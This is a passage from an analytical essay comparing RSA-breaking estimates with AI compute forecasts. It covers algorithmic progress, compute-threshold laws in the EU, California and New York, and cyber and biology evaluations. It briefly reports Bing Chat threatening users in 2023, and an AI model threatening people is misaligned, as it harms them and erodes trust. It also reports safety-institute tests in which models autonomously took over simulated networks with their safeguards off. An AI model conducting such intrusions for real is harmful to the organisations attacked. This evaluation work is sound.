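|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's score in image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Cotra's assumption | A transformative model | 2020s onwards | 1.3-fold |
| Epoch AI's 2024 result | Accuracy in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined score on many tests | Up to 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) |

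Every measurement is above Cotra's assumption, but they agree on little else.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which improvements had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models with individual improvements removed and measured how much more compute each model needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains. The total stayed below 100 even with generous allowances for untested improvements, such as better data.

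Most of the missing gain came from the Transformer, the design behind today's models. It replaced LSTMs, which process text one word after another and were the leading language models until 2017. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with the computing power used for training. It was about 77-fold at 2017 levels, and they extrapolated that an early Transformer's advantage would be 352-fold at 2023 levels. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data added another factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale. Including smaller improvements, the total gain was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold per year.

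That estimate is still 6.5 times lower than the 2024 figure, and it is extrapolated far beyond the largest model in the study, which had 29 million parameters. A small error in how fast the LSTM falls behind would change the total a lot.

In factoring, the advantages of the number field sieve and of Regev's algorithm also grow with the length of the number.

Yudkowsky wrote in his essay that, if Cotra's rate were right, about twice the compute should be enough to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, using only the methods of 2017 without the Transformer. He found that absurd. The measured 77-fold gap suggests he was right, but it also shows that one can express even a major change of design as a multiple of compute, as Cotra assumed in her model.

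A rate of algorithmic progress is therefore incomplete unless it comes with a scale and a starting point. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only part of their network at a time. If developers keep enlarging these models, their efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by about 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, which means no progress relative to the Transformer.

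Developers with small budgets have also gained less. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they credit to better hardware. This somewhat eases the worry that small groups could acquire a dangerous capability cheaply. But GPT-3 took tens of millions of times more computation than that, and nobody has shown at what scale between the two the gains become large.

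If much of the progress in methods depends on scale, it would also slow if training budgets stopped growing. Cotra and most later forecasters treat computing and methods as separate causes that multiply, but the two trends could slow at the same time.

### Compute spent outside the training run

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model picks up much of the larger model's ability, and training it can take far less compute than it took to produce that ability in the first place. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress because a distilled model's training compute doesn't include all the computing that went into producing the model.

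Distillation reduces the computing power needed for a capability only after some developer has used the full amount to train the original model. Quantum factoring has no close equivalent, because the success of one quantum computer would not by itself allow the next to be smaller. Forecasters of dangerous AI capabilities therefore have to estimate one requirement for the first developer to reach a capability and another, possibly much lower, for those who copy it. I have seen no good measurement of the difference between the two.

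Developers can also use more compute when a model answers. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, work through a problem at length before answering, so each answer takes considerably more compute. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that this reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

Training a smaller model and letting it reason for longer is the same kind of tradeoff as running a smaller quantum computer for longer. Suppose that a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and 10¹⁵ FLOP to answer a question, and that reasoning multiplies the computation per answer by 100. The developer could instead train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP that does as well without reasoning. The larger training run uses an extra 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough for the longer reasoning on about 900 million answers. A company with a billion users might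 prefer the larger training run. Somebody planning a single attack needs far fewer answers and would do better with the smaller model, just as an attacker who wants one signing key can accept Gidney's slow machine.

Measuring a quantum computation in qubit-days shows whether a lower qubit count comes with a longer running time. The AI equivalent would be the total compute used to train a model and generate all the answers a given task requires. Outsiders can seldom calculate this total because it depends on how people use the model. An estimate of training compute alone omits the compute used to generate answers, much as a qubit count alone omits running time.

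Ho and colleagues found signs of the change in their data. The growth in ability almost doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But their best-fitting date for the acceleration is April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Their method also detected accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

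### The case for compute as a predictor

Still, training compute has predicted AI progress better than most of its critics expected. Ho and colleagues placed models on their scale without using compute or dates, yet measured ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. They found that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points on average, more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A year of better methods adds about 0.3 points.

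The scale also agrees with a different kind of evidence, the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the longest ones a model can usually complete. Ho and colleagues' ability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of these tasks, while scores on individual tests with enough data to compare typically account for 62%.

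They also tested a simple forecast made in September 2024, a date they chose as close to the worst possible one for a forecaster. Reasoning models, a change of method widely described as a new paradigm, arrived just afterwards. Even so, extending the existing trend would have only slightly underestimated progress over the next twelve months.

Alexander makes a similar point about Yudkowsky's objection. By early 2026 nobody had found a wholly new approach, and larger models trained in broadly the same way had kept improving about as predicted. Yudkowsky was still right that 2050 was too late. He had argued that either existing methods would succeed early or researchers would find better ones before 2050, and so far the progress has come from existing methods.

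However, these successes are in predicting average ability. Claude models do better on a well-known programming test than their overall scores predict, and worse on a test of locating places from images, while some Gemini models show the reverse. A dangerous capability is likely to depend on particular skills, such as finding flaws in software, which a developer can strengthen without a much larger training run. Forecasters can use compute to predict that the next model will score about 3, but the scale doesn't show what a model with that score could do, or what score would be dangerous.

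### How far the comparison with RSA goes

| Feature | Breaking RSA-2048 | Reaching a dangerous AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The two prime factors of a given number | Open to interpretation |
| Method | Shor's algorithm, with steps anyone can count | Unknown until somebody succeeds |
| Test of success | Multiply the factors | Test scores and judgement |
| Lower limit | At least one physical qubit per logical qubit, for a given algorithm | None known |
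| Suitable hardware | Not yet built | In use and growing |
| When people learn what is enough | Decades before the machine exists | Usually after training the model |

AI estimates are harder to check because their target is vague. Some readers of Alexander's retrospective argued that existing models already count as artificial general intelligence, while others thought the term too unclear to be worth forecasting. Two forecasters who agree about every measurement can still predict dates years apart because they have different achievements in mind.

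Without a lower limit, it is hard to say how far the requirement could fall. Cotra estimates that a human upbringing takes about 10²⁴ operations, roughly thirty billion times less than the figure she weights most heavily for training a model. The comparison may be unfair, because evolution has already shaped the brain a baby starts with. Yudkowsky argues that a good enough designer could also run a mind on less computing than a brain uses. For Gidney's surface-code machine, by contrast, removing all the overhead of error correction would save a factor of about 640.

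People also learn late how much compute a capability needs. Cotra could rule out 10²³ FLOP only because developers had already trained models of that size and nothing transformative had happened. Small trials give limited warning because an improvement that helps more at larger scale may look unimportant in them. Developers may therefore find out how much compute is enough by training a model and then testing it.

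The lack of a known method for reaching an AI capability makes estimates of the computing it needs less reliable, and it also removes much of the reason for comparing them with the RSA estimates. Each quantum estimate describes a machine that should be large enough to break RSA, so the lowest estimate can't rise unless somebody finds a mistake in it. Nobody has shown that any of Cotra's amounts of computing would be enough, and she left a 10% chance that even the computing of all evolution would fall short. Such an estimate can turn out too low, as Frisch and Peierls's estimate of critical mass did. The long fall in the estimated number of qubits is therefore poor evidence that an estimate for an AI capability nobody has reached must be too high.

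The comparison with RSA works much better once a developer has reached a capability, because a method is then known to work and the least compute known to reproduce the result can only fall. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed AI ability falls sixfold a year, which halves it in less than five months, while the qubit count for RSA-2048 took more than a year to halve. Forecasters hardly need RSA as a guide here, because they can measure the fall in AI compute directly.

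A small error in the estimated requirement also matters less in AI. A quantum computer with half the logical qubits it needs cannot run the algorithm. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a model with half the training compute scores about 0.12 points lower, roughly a ninth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

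## Laws that use training compute as a danger line

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have each set a training compute threshold above which AI developers have extra duties. They had to choose these thresholds without knowing which abilities they would correspond to, and the thresholds stay the same while methods improve.

### What crossing the line means

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. As of 27 July 2026, the law presumed that a model belonged to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and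 keep the model secure.

A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, under guidelines summarised in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also add a smaller model to the group, based on criteria such as its number of users.

California's line is ten times higher. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its developer must publish a report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.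 They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10²⁶ line with a test for computing costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the cost test and copies California's definitions, including the revenue limit. It is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, larger ones must file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each.

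| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Can the law cover a smaller model? | Yes, if the Commission designates it | No | No |
| Can a larger general-purpose model escape? | Yes, if the provider shows it poses no systemic risk | No | Only in academic research at universities |
| Who can change the number? | European Commission | Legislature | Legislature |
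| Scheduled review | None in Article 51 | Yearly, first due by 1 January 2027 | Yearly from 2028 |

An earlier version of the California bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition, but legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations to the legislature, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

If better methods keep reducing the compute needed to train a model with a given capability, that compute will eventually fall below any fixed line. A tenfold reduction takes about 3.32 halvings. If the requirement halves every eight months, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁵ after about 27 months. If it halves every two years, the same reduction takes about 80 months.

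Researchers do not agree on a newer rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold yearly gain, which shortens the wait for the tenfold fall to 15 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses a halving time of 8.4 months for language-model training. That estimate has an uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the tenfold fall could take from 15 to 48 months.

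The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of ability, it fits a separate trend to the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level. The figure of 60 is an average with subjective weights, and the median trend is 16-fold a year.

| Assumed fall in the compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | What took 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2025 takes 10²⁵ by |
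|---|---|---|
| Halves every two years | 80 months | May 2032 |
| Halves every eight months | 27 months | December 2027 |
| Sixfold a year | 15 months | January 2027 |
| 60-fold a year | 7 months | April 2026 |

The dates start from the month California's governor signed SB 53. At the sixfold rate, the tenfold fall finishes just as New York's law takes effect.

The first developer to reach a dangerous capability will probably still exceed the compute threshold, because the largest training runs keep growing. Developers who copy the capability later can fall below the threshold as the compute required shrinks. If the first model takes 10²⁷ FLOP and the requirement halves every eight months, California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers the copies for 27 months. If the first model takes only slightly more than 10²⁶, the law stops covering copies almost at once.

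A fixed line can also cover more and more models that are no longer exceptional while it misses small ones that have become dangerous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed the EU's line by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

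### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation may overstate how fast the line decays. If the most important new methods help more at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a developer who stays at 10²⁵ FLOP gains less each year than the trend suggests. *Efficiency vs Capability* uses their work to estimate that the gain that does not depend on scale was only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take about 26 years.

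Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. One such change could close the tenfold gap between the two lines without a 27-month wait. Distillation can also give a small model much of a large one's ability. The EU partly accounts for this by counting the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but California's definition doesn't mention such data generation.

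The calculation also assumes that a given ability stays equally dangerous over time. If defenders find and repair software flaws faster, a model that could have done serious damage in 2026 may be fairly harmless in 2029. Heim and Koessler therefore regard the rate at which required compute falls as an upper limit on how quickly a regulator would have to lower the line.

### The argument for a first filter

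Heim and Koessler wrote their defence of compute thresholds at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They accept that training compute is a crude proxy for risk, but argue that a regulator needs an easy way to decide, before a model exists, whether it deserves a closer look.

A developer can estimate training compute while planning the run. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. About 4,000 of these chips would take three months to reach 10²⁵ operations. A provider that rents out that many chips can estimate how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its code.

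Capability tests measure danger more directly, but a developer can run them only once training is under way. They are also expensive, and a company can make its model look less dangerous by choosing tests the model will fail. Heim and Koessler considered "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better methods and would in principle keep a threshold from going out of date. They advised regulators against using it for now, because the result depends on the choice of performance test and outsiders would need trade secrets to check it.

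They therefore want the line to trigger notification and testing, and the test results to decide what precautions a developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly advises against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that a duty to register is a very small burden compared with the harm it might help prevent, and that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

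### The argument that the link is unstable

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker pointed out that none of the policies explained why its line should be at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. She argued that nobody could have justified the choice, because researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

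Her main evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon, which has 180 billion. Comparing parameters alone exaggerates the difference in training compute, which also depends on the amount of text. Llama 3 has about 22 times fewer parameters, but Meta trained it on about four times as much text, so it took roughly a fifth of the compute. The example still supports her point, though less strongly, because a fivefold difference matters when the European and American lines are only tenfold apart.

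Later evidence supports both sides. Across many models, average ability has kept rising with the logarithm of training compute, as Heim and Koessler's argument requires. But OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its main training run than its predecessor did, according to Epoch AI figures reported by the news site Transformer. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main run, because later training usually added about 1%. A regulator who did so would have ranked GPT-5 below its predecessor. The three laws also count later training, which now looks like the better choice.

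Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to what the thresholds are for. If crossing the line only leads to paperwork and testing, including a safe model does little harm. That is a good answer to the complaint that compute measures danger badly, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below the line. California and New York are more exposed to this problem than the EU, because their laws offer no way to cover a smaller model. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might later pose significant catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

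### Which way to move the line

Hooker proposed a line that moves to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. A moving percentile would keep the number of regulated models from becoming unmanageable, but it would make the other problem worse. If the line rose fivefold a year with the largest training runs while the compute needed for a given ability fell 2.8-fold, a new model that matched the ability of one on the line a year earlier would need only a fourteenth of the compute at the new line.

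Official plans are also unclear about whether the threshold should rise or fall. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes updates as a way to keep singling out the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold. Article 51 tells the Commission to take account of better algorithms, which could be a reason to lower it. The article also mentions more efficient hardware, though Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper chips change who can afford a training run, not what the resulting model can do.

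So far the EU has kept its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and adjusted the rules around it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties for systemic risk if its changes use more than a third of that amount, according to Pinsent Masons. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, did not change the threshold.

California has begun its first scheduled review of the law's definitions. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments until 1 June 2026 on whether to change them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Heim and Koessler claim both advantages for compute, so the review is likely to favour keeping some kind of compute line. The department also has to aim the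 definitions at models "at the frontier", which again suggests a higher line.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators will instead have to lower the threshold if a catastrophically dangerous model can be trained below it, and that eventually they may be unable to lower it further. One A100 running for a year performs about 10²² operations. If the compute needed for a capability halves every eight months, one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would reach that level in less than seven years, though a single chip's limited memory would probably be an obstacle. If the compute halves every two years, it would take about twenty years.

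### What cryptography did differently

NIST will deprecate RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035, whatever quantum computers exist by then. Suppose that in 2019 it had instead told people to replace RSA once somebody built a quantum computer with 20 million qubits. By 2026, published designs for breaking RSA needed under a million qubits, and one needed 22,593. Building any of those machines would not have triggered the rule. A training compute threshold has the same weakness, because the capability that a given amount of compute produces keeps changing.

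Scheduled review is the easiest part of the cryptographers' practice to copy, and California and New York have already adopted it. But their reviews end in recommendations, and changing the compute threshold takes a new law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about a year and a half before it takes effect. Over that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about fivefold if it halves every eight months, or fifteenfold if it falls sixfold a year. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold itself, which seems better suited to such rapid change.

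Compute laws could also borrow the idea of a safety margin. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about a factor of ten for later improvements to a trained model. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, that buffer lasts about 27 months. A legislature could go further and set a threshold that falls on a schedule, much as Lenstra and Verheul's 2001 table prescribed a longer RSA key for each year. Their overlong keys did little harm, but a compute threshold that fell too fast would bring universities and start-ups under rules meant for the largest companies. Published rates of efficiency improvement, from threefold to 60-fold a year, imply a fall of between 27-fold and 216,000-fold over three years, which is too wide a range for a fixed schedule.

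Using several indicators makes more sense than relying on training compute alone. The EU's criteria for designating a model include its capabilities, training data and whether it has at least 10,000 business users. Under such criteria, a regulator could act on a small model that performs unexpectedly well, as long as somebody tests it.

NIST's approach of setting a retirement date for RSA is hard to apply to AI, because NIST had a replacement to offer. Post-quantum cryptography does the same job as RSA, so an organisation that switches too early wastes some money but keeps its secrets. Nobody can offer AI developers a safe substitute with the same abilities, so retiring a whole class of models by a set date would mean losing what people use them for.

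Cryptographic deadlines also apply to the defenders. A bank that replaces RSA is protected even from an attacker who builds a quantum computer in secret, whereas a compute threshold affects only developers the regulator can find. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a date by which hospitals and power companies must make their systems resistant to automated attacks, whichever model is used. That would help with some dangers, but not much if a developer lost control of its own model.

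## Tests of AI systems and the demand to see danger demonstrated

California and New York wrote their laws on frontier models to prevent catastrophes that no AI system has yet caused. Some politicians, investors and researchers object that policy should respond to observed harm, much as quantum sceptics want to see a quantum computer factor 21 before they worry about RSA-2048.

### The case for waiting

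In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of such harm from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying the approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science.

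*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes these statements and several others. The investor Martin Casado wants new rules only once people understand the marginal risks of AI, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for milder ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, consider estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them.

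Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is hard to answer. Anyone can check the operation count in a resource estimate for RSA-2048, but a forecaster who gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance has no such count to offer, and ten years without a catastrophe would not prove the forecast wrong.

People who want to wait can also point to alarms that came too early. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs but was weak by today's standards. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news, then released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

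OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 did little harm, since researchers waited nine months and could partly study the model in the meantime. But OpenAI lost some credibility, and critics of later warnings still cite GPT-2. OpenAI was wrong about the danger of that model, though people now use much better ones to write spam and fake news.

### The cost of waiting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

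Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting can also prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and a good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes had led engineers to neglect warnings.

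They also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which spent decades telling governments that the science was too uncertain to justify action. Five of the 17 people who signed Bommasani's article had company ties that the article did not disclose.

The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks because the industry was denying harm that doctors had observed, whereas Lofgren and Newsom were objecting to a forecast. In 1964 the US Surgeon General had already concluded from studies of smokers that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to read an argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

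The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection all produce evidence. They list 15 such measures and argue that if these led to heavier regulation later, as some worry, it would be because the information had persuaded somebody.

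California ended up close to this position. A year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for lack of evidence, he signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules.

### Agreeing in advance what would count

Another response to the dilemma is to decide beforehand which test result will lead to which precaution. Holden Karnofsky set out this idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. A developer might promise that if its model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer will make sure users can't easily get that help. A sceptic can sign such a promise without believing the condition will ever be met, and the developer doesn't have to wait for an attack before acting.

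OpenAI has a commitment of this kind for hacking. A model reaches its "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. Before releasing a model called Astra, the company announced that it could not rule out this level of ability and had scaled up the testing of its safeguards and security. Several developers had done much the same for biology in 2025, according to a commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

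In both cases the developer acted because it could not rule out the danger, whereas those who demand a demonstration want proof that the danger exists. Acting on that basis makes the commitment far more cautious than its wording suggests, because a company that waited for a test to show the ability would act later.

The weak point of if-then commitments is that each developer writes its own condition, runs most of the tests and judges the result. The commitments also depend on the quality of the tests that trigger them. A statement carried by AAP praised the Safety Report for highlighting these commitments, but also called the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks.

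### A network that held for one model and fell to the next

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI staff estimated the job would take a human expert about 20 hours.

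They then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path for models to find. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its two successors succeeded in every run that finished. The table combines these results with those for the earlier network.

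| Network | Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the attack on Zero Energy was easier than a real one because the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

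The first condition matters least for measuring ability, because safeguards affect what the public can get a model to do, and someone who stole the model could remove them. The lack of defenders matters more, because a real attacker has to avoid being noticed. The head start matters most, because it leaves open whether the models would have got in without the extra access. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate of a little under 80%.

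Even so, the result has the kind of control that the QDay Prize lacked. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and never succeeded, so not every recent model could break into the network.

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". They build such tests for a living and had seen a model finish the easier network seven months before.

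### Why a test can read zero for so long

An attack on a company network is a chain of steps, and one failure can end it. Suppose a chain has n steps and a model succeeds at each with probability p. Its chance of finishing is then

p^n.

The Last Ones has 32 steps. The table shows how the chance of finishing changes as a model becomes more reliable, along with the average number of steps it completes before its first failure.

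| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing | Chance of at least one finish in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% | 88% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% | Almost 100% |

When the model's success rate per step rises from 80% to 90%, it gets more than twice as far on average, but a tester who runs it ten times at each rate and counts only complete takeovers will usually record zero both times. When the rate rises from 90% to 99%, the model goes from failing most runs to completing most of them. Errors compound in the same way across quantum gates, which is why gates accurate enough to factor 15 could not factor 21.

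The actual results follow the formula only loosely. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. If all steps were equally hard, those averages would imply that the models finish about 21% and 46% of their runs, respectively. Instead, Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs and Mythos Preview finished three. Ten runs are too few to rule out bad luck, but a more likely reason is that some steps are much harder than others and models get stuck on them.

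A pass-or-fail score also can't distinguish between models that always pass. Both Astra models have a perfect record on Zero Energy, yet the newer one needed about a third of the time and 40% of the money. The cost is a better guide than the score to how many attackers could afford such an attack.

### What partial credit adds

No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026, but counting the steps models completed would have given a sceptic some warning, since a model that gets halfway through a company network clearly has some ability. AISI also sets puzzles that test one skill at a time. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

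Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, uses tasks at several levels of difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a much higher success rate for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks involving real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

So the older model, which scored nothing on Zero Energy, could already do about one in six of these tasks. Graded scores showed an ability that the range did not. But they also rose abruptly, and nobody could have worked out from Sol's 14% that its successor would reach 63%. The difficulty labels don't rank the tasks reliably either, since both models did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. The zero in the bottom row might mean that elite tasks are far beyond current models, or that the next model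 will solve some of them.

Trends can help with timing, but they have underestimated the pace of progress. Like METR, AISI tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, here only in cybersecurity. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. These rates imply 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold growth over a year, respectively. Mythos Preview and another new model, GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. According to The Decoder, they did so well that the tests could no longer measure them properly.

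Error rates in quantum computing are a better guide than AI test scores in one respect. Theory gives the error rate a machine needs to break RSA-2048, so an experimenter who measures the error rate of a logical qubit knows roughly how far there is to go. When an AI model completes 22 of 32 steps in an exercise, the result shows only how close it came to finishing that exercise. Nobody knows what score on any test corresponds to an attack that could, for instance, shut down a country's hospitals.

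### Novices in a laboratory

The best experiment on biological risk favoured the sceptics. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave some participants access to mid-2025 AI models and limited the rest to the internet. Participants then attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the set, a difference that chance could easily explain.

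The trial is much closer to the feared situation than a written exam is. Many people had inferred from models' good scores on biology questions that the models could make a novice dangerous. The trial suggests that knowing what to do was not the main obstacle, at least with the models of that time.

The study's main measure was pass-or-fail, though, and so few people passed that it could have detected only a large effect. Four people in the AI group completed the set, compared with five in the other group. Even if ten people in the AI group had completed it, twice as many as in the other, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The AI group did somewhat better on partial measures. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and probably got further through the intermediate steps, but none of the differences on individual tasks was clear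 enough to rule out chance.

The result is therefore evidence against a large benefit from those models, but it provides little evidence about a small benefit or about later models. The participants worked in the summer of 2025, and the results came out the following February, after developers had released newer systems. A government that relied on trials like this would always be regulating models at least half a year old.

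### Dated predictions on both sides

Sceptics have sometimes been wrong by decades. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or longer to beat humans at the board game Go. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed in *Wired* that it would take about ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016.

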